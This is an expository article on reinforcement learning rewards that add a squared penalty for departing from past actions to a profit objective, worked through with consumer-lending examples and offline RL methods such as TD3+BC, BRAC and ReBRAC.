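# Rewarding profit while penalising departure from past behaviour: effects on learned policies and their interpretability

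## What does a reward for both profit and imitation consist of?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions from a numerical score, the reward, that follows each decision. When the decisions are prices, loans or investments, the natural reward is profit. Designers sometimes subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the program's decision and the one that people, or an older system, made in similar circumstances. The program is then rewarded both for making money and for resembling past practice, and these two goals can conflict. Most research on such penalties concerns learning from fixed records, often tested on simulated robots. Fewer studies concern finance and pricing.

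### The lender's problem

Suppose a lender receives an application for a car loan and has to quote an interest rate. The *state*, s, is everything the lender has on record about the application at that moment. The *action*, a, is the rate the lender quotes. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2022) sets the problem up this way, with a state that includes the applicant's credit score, the amount and length of the loan, competitors' rates and the prime rate. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action given the state, and it can be a neural network, a printed rate card or an underwriter's own judgement.

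A reward based on expected profit alone must account for applicants who turn the loan down and so pay no interest. Khraishi and Okhrati multiply the probability that the applicant accepts by the expected gain on an accepted loan. That gain is the margin over the cost of capital if the borrower repays, minus half the cost of capital if the borrower defaults, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lender offers $20,000 over five years, its capital costs 4%, and the borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting. At a rate of 7%, the margin is about $1,660, and if 40% of such applicants accept, expected profit is about $563. At 9%, the margin rises to about $2,810. If acceptance then falls to 25%, expected profit is about $633, or $70 more than at 7%.

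Lending decisions also have later effects. High rates, for example, may deter safe borrowers more than risky ones, which changes the mix of people who owe the lender money. The *value function*, Q(s,a), is meant to include these effects. It estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, usually giving less weight to distant rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares this discounted sum to present discounted value in economics.

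A lender can hardly learn a value function in the textbook way, by trying actions and seeing what happens. Khraishi and Okhrati point out that a program starting from scratch would quote bad rates to real people while it learned, which would lose the lender money and damage its reputation, and that some organisations forbid live price experiments. Feedback is also slow, because a loan can run for years before anyone knows what it earned.

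The lender has a file of old loans. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of records like this one, without trying out new actions. Rawat gives the example of a firm that inherits a decade of transaction logs and wants better prices without running experiments. The rule that produced the recorded actions is called the *behaviour policy*, though in lending it is often not a single rule. Phillips, Simsek and van Ryzin (2013), in *The Effects of Field Price Discretion on Credit Pricing and Risk*, describe a common arrangement in which headquarters draws up a rate sheet and sales staff in the field set each customer's actual rate within guidelines. The recorded rate then depends on both the rate sheet and the salesperson's judgement, and the record may not show how much each contributed.

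*Behaviour cloning*, the most cautious use of the file, trains a policy only to reproduce the recorded actions. It requires no profit figures and is not designed to improve on the old practice. The penalised reward lies between cloning and pursuing profit alone.

### The formula

The reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s,a) = profit(s,a) − λ‖a − h(s)‖²

Here profit(s,a) is the expected profit just described, and h(s) is the *historical action*, what the lender did in that situation in the past. The double bars denote distance. For a single interest rate, that is the gap between the new rate and the old one. If the action has several parts, say a rate and a fee, the squared distance is the sum of the squared gaps. Squaring penalises large departures disproportionately, so doubling the gap quadruples the penalty. This squared distance is the *L2 penalty*, after the mathematical name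 for straight-line distance. The number λ (lambda), the *penalty weight*, sets how much the gap matters. When λ is zero, only profit counts, and as λ grows, the reward gets closer to one for pure imitation.

If the lender in the $20,000 loan example used to charge such applicants 7%, quoting 9% now incurs a penalty. With λ at 20, that penalty is 20 × 2² = $80, which lowers the reward for 9% from $633 to $553. Quoting 7% incurs no penalty, so its reward stays at $563. The old rate now has the higher reward of the two, though the profit estimates have not changed.

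The λ of 20 in this example is in dollars per squared percentage point, so that the squared gap in rates can be converted to dollars and subtracted from profit. If rates were stored as fractions, 0.07 instead of 7, λ would have to be 200,000 for the same effect. A value of λ therefore can't be interpreted without the units of the action and the profit, and a weight of 1 is no more neutral than any other. *Advancing Renewable Electricity Consumption With Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a similar reward for a pricing program, profit margin minus the squared gap between renewable supply and demand, with both weights initially set to 1. This gap doesn't measure departure from past behaviour, but its effect on the reward depends on units in the same way. Measuring energy in megawatt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours would make the squared term a million times smaller, and the reward would then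 depend almost entirely on margin.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) notes that designers can put the penalty either in the reward itself or in the objective that the training procedure optimises. The formula above puts it in the reward, so the value function adds up future penalties along with future profits. *SPACeR* (2025), a method for training simulated drivers, also puts it in the reward, using a term that scores each action by how likely a human driver would be to take it. Much of offline reinforcement learning leaves the penalty out of the reward and applies it only when the program adjusts its policy. The choice makes no difference for a one-off loan, but it matters when today's rate affects tomorrow's applicants.

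The name "L2" can be confusing, because in most of machine learning L2 regularisation means *weight decay*, a penalty on the size of a network's internal parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) writes it as c × |θ|², where θ stands for all the parameters together, and explains that it is meant to prevent overfitting, in which large parameters cancel one another to fit a few data points too closely. *Plasticine* (2025) describes a variant that penalises the distance between the current parameters and the ones the network started with. Both penalties apply to the network's parameters rather than the rates it quotes, and weight decay does not refer to what the lender used to charge. A network with small parameters can quote rates far from past practice, and two networks with very different parameters can quote the same rates to everybody.

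### What "history" can refer to

The symbol h(s) looks innocent, and much depends on what the designer puts there.

The imitation term may compare the policy's action with the one recorded for the same case. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the squared-error form of behaviour cloning as the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, averaged over the data. But two applicants with identical files may have received rates of 6% and 8%, and a new applicant has no recorded rate. The designer can then estimate the average action in similar cases, here 7%.

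These two choices have nearly the same effect on training. If a policy quotes a rate a to both applicants, its average squared distance from 6 and 8 equals (a − 7)² + 1. The 1 is the spread in the records, which no policy can change, so both choices pull the policy towards 7. Both also lose whatever the salesperson knew that the file omits. That knowledge may be valuable. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, a study of a car-loan lender whose local sales staff could adjust rates, estimates that their adjustments improved profits by about 11% on average. A policy that uses only the file can copy the typical adjustment but cannot identify which customers called for it.

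"History" can also mean the system's own previous action. *From Stress to Strategy* (Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro, 2026) models Canada's six largest banks this way. Each quarter, a simulated bank chooses changes to its balance sheet to raise its expected return and stay clear of regulatory minimums. It incurs a quadratic penalty on those changes, with a separate weight for each category of asset or liability. (The banks solve an optimisation problem and don't use reinforcement learning.) The reference point moves with the bank, so a lender with this kind of penalty could drift from 7% to 12% in small steps over a few years and incur little penalty, while a fixed h(s) of 7% would penalise the full distance from 7% every time. Penalising departure from the previous action therefore slows change, but preserves old practice only for a while.

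The last candidate is an expert's action, such as what the best underwriter would have quoted rather than what the branch did quote. Research on driving uses this version. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), the experts are human drivers, whose actions are partly reconstructed because the researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded positions and speeds. Driving studies also tend to measure distance by *KL divergence*, which compares whole probability distributions over actions, whereas the L2 penalty compares single actions. If both policies' actions follow normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. Evidence about one measure is therefore some evidence about the other, though less so when the distributions have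 odd shapes.

### Why designers add the term

In offline reinforcement learning, the usual reason for penalising departure from past behaviour is distrust of the profit estimates. Suppose the lender's records contain rates between 5% and 10%. A model fitted to them will also produce a profit figure for 16%, but the records contain no loan at that rate to check it against. A program that searches for the highest estimate will tend to choose actions whose profit is overestimated. When decisions follow one another, these errors spread because the value of one action depends on estimates for later ones. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how extrapolation errors can propagate through learning in this way. Rawat cites experiments from 2019 in which standard algorithms, trained only on records from a mediocre policy, ended up worse than that policy. A penalty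 on distance keeps the search near actions that somebody has tried. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents such soft penalties as a compromise that allows some movement while discouraging actions the data do not support.

However, distance from h(s) is only a proxy for lack of data, and sometimes a poor one. If the lender charged half of its similar applicants 5% and the other half 9%, h(s) is the average, 7%. The penalty at 7% is therefore zero, even though the records contain no loans at that rate.

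Another motive is that people may overrule a recommendation that departs too far from their habits. The fashion retailer Zara had this problem with a system that recommended clearance prices. Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca studied the managers' responses in *Believing in Analytics* and identified lack of trust, and the resulting bias towards the status quo, as a major obstacle to such tools. According to the business school IESE, managers who followed the recommendations in a pilot raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, but after the wider launch managers ignored the system's prices, sometimes more than half the time. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) treats the problem formally. People are likely to follow a mixture of the old policy and the recommended one, so the recommendation should allow for how far they will follow it.

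This evidence shows that staff non-compliance is a real problem and costs money, but it doesn't test whether a squared penalty makes staff more willing to comply. A lender could also find a half-point rate change easier to defend to regulators than a five-point one, but this argument rests only on plausibility.

The remaining motive is realism. Here the penalty is meant to make simulated banks behave like real ones, which may be far from perfect profit-maximisers. Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro therefore estimate their quadratic weights instead of choosing them by judgement. They fit the weights, along with the model's other behavioural parameters, so that the simulated banks' portfolio changes match those of the real banks between 2015 and 2025. If banks are slow to move from their current portfolio to the profitable one, the estimated adjustment cost is high.

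Simulated driving allows a more direct comparison of behaviour with and without an anchor. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, rewarded simulated cars only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. They warn that this reward permits driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They then added a KL penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among replayed human traffic, the share of runs with a collision that was the program's fault fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. With an anchor cloned from only ten minutes of data, the total collision rate rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, so the benefit of the penalty is limited by how well the anchor estimates past behaviour.

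These motives call for different values of λ. If the penalty is meant to guard against bad estimates, λ should fall as the records improve. If it is meant to win staff acceptance, λ depends on how much change the staff will tolerate, and better data are no reason to lower it. In a simulation, the right λ is the one that reproduces the behaviour of the real firms, even if that lowers profit.

Suppose the lender's new system quotes an applicant 7.4% where past practice was 7%. It is impossible to tell from the rate alone whether the system found a better price and the penalty held it back a little, or whether it in effect copied the old rate card and added some noise. The most important questions about any such policy are whether it still optimises and whether anyone can tell why it acts as it does.

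## How does a squared penalty change the chosen action?

For a single decision with a simple profit curve, the program chooses a weighted average of the most profitable action and the historical one. A few lines of algebra give the weights and the profit lost to the penalty.

### One decision

Let a* be the action with the highest estimated profit, and suppose that profit falls off on either side of it as a parabola:

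profit(a) = profit(a*) − (k/2)(a − a*)²

The number k is the *curvature*. A large k means that profit drops quickly as the action moves away from a*. Real profit curves, such as the car lender's margin multiplied by its acceptance rate, are not exact parabolas, but smooth curves usually resemble one near their peak.

The program maximises this profit minus λ(a − h)². At the maximum the slope is zero, so

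k(a* − a) = 2λ(a − h)

The left side is the profit from moving slightly further towards a*, and the right side is the extra penalty for doing so. Solving for a gives

a = (k·a* + 2λ·h) / (k + 2λ)

History's weight in this average is the *imitation share*:

w = 2λ / (k + 2λ)

At w = 0 the program chooses a*, and at w = 1 it copies h.

Suppose that the lender used to charge 10%, that estimated profit peaks at 14%, and that k is 2, in dollars per squared percentage point. Raising the rate from 10% to 14% would then add $16 of expected profit per application. The penalty reduces that gain as follows.

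| λ | Imitation share w | Rate charged | Extra profit over 10% | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14% | $16 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12% | $12 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 11% | $7 | 44% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10.4% | $3.04 | 19% |

The last column equals 1 − w² because the program stops short of the peak by a fraction w of the full distance, and on a parabola the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. The first steps away from the old rate therefore add the most profit. At 10%, profit is rising by $8 per percentage point, but at 13% it is rising by only $2, so half the move collects three quarters of the gain. A light penalty also gives up very little, since an imitation share of 0.1 loses only 1% of the gain. But for any fixed λ above zero the program still stops short of a*, and this matters most when past practice was poor.

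The imitation share w depends on the curvature k but not on the distance between a* and h. With k at 2 and λ at 3, the program makes a quarter of the profitable move, whether the full move is half a point or eight points. Suppose a second group of applicants compares offers carefully, so that k is 18, while the old rate is still 10% and the best rate 14%. With λ still at 3, w falls to 0.25 and the program charges them 13%, against 11% for the first group. Someone who saw only the two rates might conclude that the second group was more profitable at high rates, but the groups differ only in how quickly profit falls as the rate moves away from 14%.

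Whatever the shape of the profit curve, the program's choice never has a lower estimated profit than the historical action, h. The program can always choose h, which incurs no penalty, so it departs from h only if the extra estimated profit at least covers the penalty. If the estimate is wrong, the real profit can still be lower than at h.

In *Proximal Algorithms*, Parikh and Boyd (2013) study the general problem of minimising a cost plus the squared distance to a given point, and describe the result as a compromise between the two. Their λ equals 1/(2λ) in the notation used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty. The scale is also reversed in TD3+BC, an offline reinforcement learning method that Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built by adding one term to an existing algorithm called TD3. Their policy maximises λQ(s,a) minus the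 squared distance to the recorded action, so a larger λ means less imitation. Dividing their objective by λ gives the distance a weight of 1/λ, which corresponds to the λ used here.

With Q in place of profit, the formula for a gives the ideal choice in each state separately. A neural network can't always produce that choice, because it uses the same parameters for every state, and a change that improves one quote may worsen another.

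### Several actions at once

A lender may choose a rate and an upfront fee together. Curvature then becomes a matrix K, which records how profit bends when either action changes and when both do. The same algebra gives

a − h = (K + 2λI)⁻¹ K (a* − h)

where I is the identity matrix. This is easier to read along the *principal directions* of K, the combinations of changes whose effects on the slope of profit do not mix. Along a principal direction with curvature κ (kappa), the program makes a fraction

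κ / (κ + 2λ)

of the profitable move. Where profit is sharply curved, most of the departure from history survives. Where it is nearly flat, the program stays close to h.

Suppose the fee is measured in units that each cost a borrower as much as one percentage point on the rate. Borrowers care a lot about the total and little about the split. Let κ be 18 for raising the rate and fee together and 0.2 for raising one while cutting the other. The best change from past practice is +3 on the rate and +1 on the fee, which is the same as +2 on both plus a shift of 1 from fee to rate. With λ at 1, the program makes 90% of the joint increase and 9% of the shift, ending at about +1.9 on the rate and +1.7 on the fee.

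The fee has therefore moved further from its past level than it would have under pure profit-seeking. The penalty necessarily reduces the overall distance from past behaviour, but an individual part of the decision can still move further away. The program also keeps about 99% of the possible gain, because the move it gave up would have added almost nothing to profit.

Even in a flat direction, a squared penalty can keep the policy from earning a lot of profit if the best action is far from past behaviour. If κ is 0.2 and the best action lies 30 units away, the full move is worth $90, but with λ at 1 the program collects only 17% of it.

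The same fraction appears in *ridge regression*, which fits a linear model while penalising the squared size of its coefficients. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that ridge multiplies the fit along each principal direction of the data by d²/(d² + λ), where d² measures how much the data vary in that direction. Both penalties shrink the weakest directions most, but ridge pulls coefficients towards zero, whereas the imitation penalty pulls actions towards h.

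The statistical justification for ridge doesn't fully apply here. A small d² means that the data contain little information about a direction, so shrinking there reduces noise but adds some bias. Hastie also interprets the penalty as a Bayesian prior belief that the coefficients lie near zero, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of that belief. By analogy, h would be a prior guess at the best rate, which the program would revise using the profit data. But κ measures only how sharply *estimated* profit curves, not how many loans the estimate is based on. A sharply curved estimate therefore pulls the chosen rate away from h just as strongly when it is fitted to five loans as when it is fitted to five thousand.

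### When the pull is strong

The condition for the best action can be rearranged, for any smooth profit curve, as

a = h + (profit gradient at a) / (2λ)

The *gradient* is the slope of profit in each part of the action. This equation is exact but has a on both sides. When λ is large, a is close to h, and the gradient at h is a good substitute:

a ≈ h + (profit gradient at h) / (2λ)

A strongly penalised policy is thus past practice plus a small step in the direction that increases profit fastest, so the formula might also explain individual decisions. Parikh and Boyd derive the same limit and interpret it as one step of gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks.

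In the lender example, the gradient at 10% is $8 per point. When λ is 9, the approximation gives 10.44%, close to the exact 10.4%. It gives 11.33% instead of 11% when λ is 3, and 14% instead of 12% when λ is 1. When λ is below 1, it overshoots the most profitable rate. On a parabola with curvature k, the formula overestimates the move by a fraction k/(2λ), so it is accurate only if 2λ is many times k.

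Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, turned this idea into a training method. They reason that if a policy stays close to past actions, only the value function near those actions matters, and a straight line approximates it well there. In the version closest to the L2 penalty, they move the cloned action a fixed distance along the gradient of Q. They tested this on three sets of records from a simulated walking robot, using a scale on which an expert policy scores about 100. The step raised the cloned policy's average score from 71 to 80, from 20 to 57 and from 74 to 111. The smallest gain is within the spread between training runs, but in the other two cases a single small step away from past actions improved the score a lot, at least for robots.

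Some methods limit the distance from past behaviour instead of penalising it. Parikh and Boyd show that, for one convex problem, every penalty corresponds to some limit, and a limit that binds corresponds to some penalty. However, the correspondence changes from state to state. With λ at 9, an applicant whose profit gradient is $8 gets a step of about 0.44 points, and one whose gradient is $2 gets about 0.11. A fixed limit that binds for both applicants would move their rates equally far, though the second move earns much less. Under a single λ, unlike a single distance limit, the size of a departure therefore indicates the estimated stakes.

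### Noisy records and divided practice

So far h has been one known number. TD3+BC instead compares the policy's action with each recorded one, which pulls it towards their average, as with the two applicants quoted 6% and 8%. To see this in general, let A be the recorded action in a given state and m its average in that state. Writing a − A as (a − m) + (m − A) and squaring gives

average of (a − A)² = (a − m)² + variance of A

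The cross term disappears because A − m has mean zero, and the variance doesn't depend on a. With unlimited data, the results above therefore hold with m in place of h.

The spread of past decisions therefore does not affect the choice. The penalty pulls equally hard towards 10% whether every employee always charged 10% or they charged anything from 4% to 16% and averaged 10%. This is odd if the purpose is to stay near evidence, since the varied records contain evidence about many more rates. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* and propose a separate weight for each state, with a weaker pull where recorded actions vary widely.

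When past practice is split, the penalty can also reduce profit by pulling the program towards a rate that nobody charged. Suppose half of the lender's branches charged a certain kind of applicant 6% and the other half 14%, and that 14% is the most profitable rate. The average is 10%, so the figures in the table apply, and with λ at 3 the program charges 11%. The nearest recorded rate is three points away, so the penalty has moved the program from a rate with plenty of evidence to one with none.

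The harm from choosing an average action depends on how well the actions between the camps perform. With a smooth profit curve, 11% is a mediocre price but not a disaster. A driver who must pass an obstacle on the left or the right fares worse, because the average path leads into the obstacle. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), a study of imitation without a profit term, reports this kind of failure in its baseline policies, which settled on a path between the valid ones and never completed the task.

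One remedy is to model the camps separately. Li and colleagues represent past behaviour as a mixture of several bell curves, take a small step from the centre of each towards higher estimated value, and keep the result with the highest estimate. They also take a step from the pooled average and use that result instead if its estimated value is higher. In the lender's case, the candidates would start from 6%, 14% and roughly 10%, and the program would choose the one that started from 14%.

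Cai and colleagues instead change the distance measure so that it favours one cluster of recorded actions over the middle ground between clusters. On nine sets of simulated-robot records that mixed random behaviour with better behaviour, their method scored 62.0 on average, against 49.4 for TD3+BC. This is weak evidence that favouring one cluster helped, because the method also varies the penalty's weight by state and its working formula departs from the theory. The formula takes the squared distance from the policy's action to a recorded action and subtracts, with equal weight, the squared distance from the policy's action to the midpoint of two actions drawn at random from the data. On average, the squares of the policy's own action cancel, leaving a push of constant strength in the direction from the average action in the data to the average action in that state. This push does not favour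 either cluster over the gap between them.

### Absolute distance

Fujimoto and Gu see "no fundamental argument" for preferring one measure of distance to another as a defence against bad value estimates, but the choice does affect which decisions move away from past behaviour. An *L1 penalty*, λ|a − h|, is proportional to the absolute gap. Its slope stays constant as the gap closes, so it penalises even the smallest departure at λ per point. The program departs from h only if the profit slope there exceeds λ, and it then stops λ/k short of a*. Parikh and Boyd call this operation soft thresholding.

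The table compares the two penalties for five applicants who all used to pay 10%, again with k at 2. The squared penalty has a weight of 3 and the absolute penalty has a weight of 6, so both lead to the same chosen rate when the best rate is 14%.

| Most profitable rate | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 10.13% | 10% |
| 11% | 10.25% | 10% |
| 12% | 10.5% | 10% |
| 14% | 11% | 11% |
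| 18% | 12% | 15% |

The squared penalty changes every applicant's rate a little. The absolute (L1) penalty leaves three applicants' rates unchanged and moves the last one's by five points instead of eight. If most applicants' best rates are close to their old ones, an L1 penalty therefore produces a policy that keeps the old rate in most cases and makes large changes in a few. This makes it a poor choice for a designer whose main worry is extreme quotes.

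Hastie describes the same contrast in regression, where ridge shrinks every coefficient and the *lasso*, which uses an L1 penalty, sets some to exactly zero. When a decision has several parts, an L1 penalty on each part can lead the lender to change the rate but keep the old fee. A penalty on unsquared straight-line distance applies to the decision as a whole, so the lender either keeps both the old rate and the old fee or is free to change them together.

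Finance theory reaches similar conclusions about trading costs, where an investor's current holdings correspond to h. According to *Trading with Small Price Impact* (2014), quadratic costs are so low for small trades that an investor should trade constantly, while costs proportional to the size of the trade create a *no-trade region* around the ideal portfolio. *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) adds that the best position under quadratic costs alone is a moving average of past trading signals, so it always lags behind the target.

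A designer can combine the two penalties. In the one-decision case, adding a squared term to an L1 penalty leaves the same decisions unchanged, because the squared term has zero slope at h, but shortens the moves that do occur. With repeated trading, however, the 2015 paper finds that a small quadratic cost narrows the no-trade region without removing it. *Optimal Investment and Consumption Strategies with General Cost Structure under CRRA Utility* (2023) likewise concludes that the fixed or proportional part of the cost determines whether the region exists. These mathematical results assume that the costs are known and that the trader does not have to learn the profit curve from records.

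### KL divergence

For normal distributions with the same fixed variance, a KL penalty is a rescaled squared distance. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) works this out for an action with several parts, dividing each part's squared gap by twice its own variance. If the variances come from past practice, a one-point change is penalised less where past decisions varied a lot. If staff rates had a standard deviation of half a point, a KL penalty with weight β (beta) would act like an L2 penalty with λ = 2β. With a standard deviation of two points, λ would be β/8, sixteen times weaker. Dividing by the variance also removes the need to choose common units for rates and fees.

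Without the restriction to normal distributions, the KL penalty does something quite different. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under a KL penalty, a standard result in which the probability of each action is proportional to

(its past probability) × exp(reward / β)

The policy reweights past actions instead of averaging them. In the earlier example, the branches charged 6% and 14%. With k at 2 and the peak at 14%, charging the higher rate earns $64 more. If β is 32, the odds in favour of 14% rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the policy charges 14% in 88% of cases, 6% in the rest, and never 11%.

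Drawing rates from the reweighted distribution has drawbacks for a lender. Two identical applicants can receive rates eight points apart by chance, and the policy can never offer a rate that nobody charged before, however profitable it looks. The L2 penalty allows new rates, but it does not depend on whether anyone has charged them before. When past rates follow a single bell curve and profit is a quadratic function of the rate, the reweighted distribution is also a bell curve, centred exactly on the L2 solution with λ = β/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of past rates.

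Many systems can only represent a policy with one peak, and the result then also depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. Cai and colleagues explain that the *forward* version averages over past actions and penalises a policy for missing any of them, so a single-peaked policy spreads across both camps and the gap between them. The *reverse* version averages over the policy's own actions and penalises those that are absent from the records, so the policy settles on one camp. The reweighting formula above also comes from the reverse version, but an unrestricted policy can keep both camps. *BRAC+* (2021) gives an example of the same problem with maximum mean discrepancy, a way of comparing two distributions through samples, in which the best-fitting single bell curve sits between two camps, where there are hardly any data.

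*BRAC+* includes a proof that the values of two policies can differ by any amount even when the KL divergence between them is small. For example, if a lender's old rate was 10% and the law caps interest at 10.2%, raising the rate by 0.3 points is a small change by every measure above, but it makes the loan unlawful.

### Profit with several peaks

The closed-form results all assumed that profit has a single peak. Suppose instead that it has one peak at 11%, where the lender keeps its present customers, and another, $20 higher, at 17%, where it serves a smaller group that other lenders refuse. Let k be 2 around each peak and the old rate be 10%.

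The program charges 14.1% when λ is 0.70 but 10.6% when λ is 0.75. Between those values, the penalty for approaching the far peak begins to outweigh that peak's advantage, so the best action jumps from one side of the valley to the other. The extra profit over the old rate drops from about $12.70 to about $0.80. With a single parabola, a small change in λ always meant a small change in the rate, but here it can change both the rate and the profit sharply. A designer who tests only a few values of λ may not anticipate the jump.

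The imitation share is no longer a reliable summary either, because it depends on which peak is used as the standard. A rate of 10.6% looks like heavy imitation when compared with the best rate of 17%, but moderate imitation when compared with the nearer peak, since it is over half of the way there. The strong-pull formula still holds when λ is large enough, but it uses only the slope at the old rate, h. That slope points towards whichever peak is uphill from h, and the better peak may lie in the opposite direction.

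Most programs train by taking small steps that raise the reward, without comparing all possible actions. With λ at 0.5, a search that starts at the old rate stops at about 10.7%, although a rate of nearly 15% would give a higher penalised reward. Even with no penalty, it would stop at 11%. A stronger penalty can make the search more dependable, because above λ = 2 the penalised reward has only one peak, but this removes the more profitable option. The penalty may therefore be keeping a policy near past practice, or the search may have started there and never got past the lower rewards between the two peaks.

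## What changes when decisions follow one another?

The rate on today's car loan influences who applies next month, which borrowers stay, and how much risk the lender carries when it next quotes a rate. Over such a sequence of decisions, an imitation penalty can lead to different policies depending on whether it is part of the reward or applied only when the program adjusts its policy. Whether the historical action is fixed or changes with the system also matters more than it does for a single decision.

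### Where the penalty goes

Most of the offline methods discussed here train two things in alternation. One is the value function, Q, or *critic*. The program takes a recorded step, which consists of a state s, an action a, the profit r and the next state s′, and adjusts Q(s,a) towards a target:

r + γQ(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action that the current policy would take in the next state. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1, gives later profit less weight. The program also adjusts the policy, or *actor*, towards actions with a high Q.

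The penalty can go in the reward, so that r becomes r − λ‖a − h(s)‖² before training starts. It can go in the policy's training, where the policy's action π(s) then maximises

Q(s,π(s)) − λ‖π(s) − h(s)‖²

Or it can go in the target for the value function, which becomes

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − λ‖a′ − h(s′)‖²]

If the penalty is included in the reward or the value target, Q predicts profit minus future penalties for departing from past behaviour. If the penalty is used only in training the policy, Q predicts profit alone, and the penalty applies to each decision separately.

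Suppose the lender can steer a customer towards either a refinancing or a simple renewal next year, and both routes cost the same today. The old rate is already the best one for renewals, but it is four points away from the best one for refinancings. With k at 2 and λ at 3, as in the earlier examples, the policy will move the refinancing rate one point, a quarter of the way to the best rate.

| | Refinancing | Renewal |
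|---|---|---|
| Highest possible profit | $40 | $30 |
| Profit the policy will earn | $31 | $30 |
| Penalty | $3 | $0 |
| Profit minus penalty | $28 | $30 |

The program steers the customer towards refinancing if Q counts only profit, but towards renewal if Q also counts penalties, because imitating past practice after a renewal sacrifices little profit. The penalty discourages the program from entering states where past practice was furthest from the best action, and these often have the most room for improvement. Avoiding them makes sense if λ represents a real drawback of changing past practice, such as staff resistance, but is harder to justify if λ is only a safeguard against bad profit estimates.

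Putting the penalty in the reward can also have no effect. If h is the logged action, a equals h in every record, so the penalty is always zero, whatever the value of λ. If h is instead the average of similar cases, the two applicants who were quoted 6% and 8% each incur a penalty of λ, which Q can learn from. But Q learns only from the spread of past decisions and has to extrapolate to rates that nobody charged. If staff quoted everyone in the same situation the same rate, the penalty is zero again. An offline program therefore has to calculate the penalty at the action its policy would take, as the other two placements do. The problem does not arise in a simulator, where the program's own actions earn the rewards.

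### Tests of the placements

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) introduces a framework called BRAC (behaviour regularised actor critic) to compare such choices. Its "value penalty" version applies the same penalty in the value target and the policy's training. The value target covers departures from the next step onwards, and the policy's training adds the one for the current step, so together they have the intended effect of a penalty in the reward. The "policy regularization" version applies the penalty only in the policy's training.

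They trained both versions on records from four simulated robots, using five datasets of a million steps each per robot. The value penalty scored slightly higher in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. The distances they tried included KL divergence but not the L2 penalty. They chose the settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a lender working only from old files cannot do.

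*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) uses squared distance as the penalty. Its method, ReBRAC, builds on TD3+BC, which applies a penalty only when training the policy. ReBRAC adds a second penalty, with its own weight, to the value target. This penalty compares the action the policy would take in the next state with the action recorded there. Tarasov and colleagues removed one component of ReBRAC at a time and averaged the scores over 36 robot datasets.

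| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both penalties, separate weights | 72.2 |
| Both penalties, one shared weight | 71.6 |
| Penalty in the policy's training only | 71.5 |
| Penalty in the value target only | 11.4 |

The version with a shared weight is the closest to putting the penalty in the reward, but it isn't an exact match because ReBRAC rescales Q when it trains the policy. It scored almost the same as the version that penalises only the policy, so whether Q counted future penalties hardly mattered on these tasks. Removing the value penalty lowered scores most on maze tasks, from 75.3 to 72.2, but scores on a single maze varied much more than that between training runs. Removing layer normalisation from the critic network cut the overall average to 38.0.

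The collapse to 11.4 occurs because the penalty in the value target lowers the value of *arriving* in a state where the policy will depart from history, but does not affect the choice made there. Once the program is in that state, Q compares the available actions without any penalty for the current choice. The result is therefore weak evidence about penalties in the reward, which do cover the current action.

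Value penalties can also make training unstable. *FOCAL* (2020), a study of learning across several related tasks, found that on complex tasks a value penalty usually needed an extremely large weight for training to converge. The learned values then became hugely negative, and the corrections to the critic grew uncontrollably. With a penalty on the policy alone, the learned values stayed close to the real ones. A lender's managers could then read Q as a profit forecast in dollars.

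However, penalising only the policy does not guarantee a sound critic. *BRAC+* proves that, under mild assumptions, learned values can still diverge, and adds a term to the critic's training to address this. Penalising only the policy nevertheless remains in use. In *Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models*, Espinosa-Dice, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a much more flexible kind of policy, but they too put imitation in the policy's training and use an ordinary value target.

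### Why the penalty changes the best policy

Designers often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster, a practice called *reward shaping*. Some additions leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified them. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

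γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen (2016) goes through the proof in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The added rewards cancel along any sequence of states except for the potential of the starting state, so the new value of each action is Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, their ranking stays the same.

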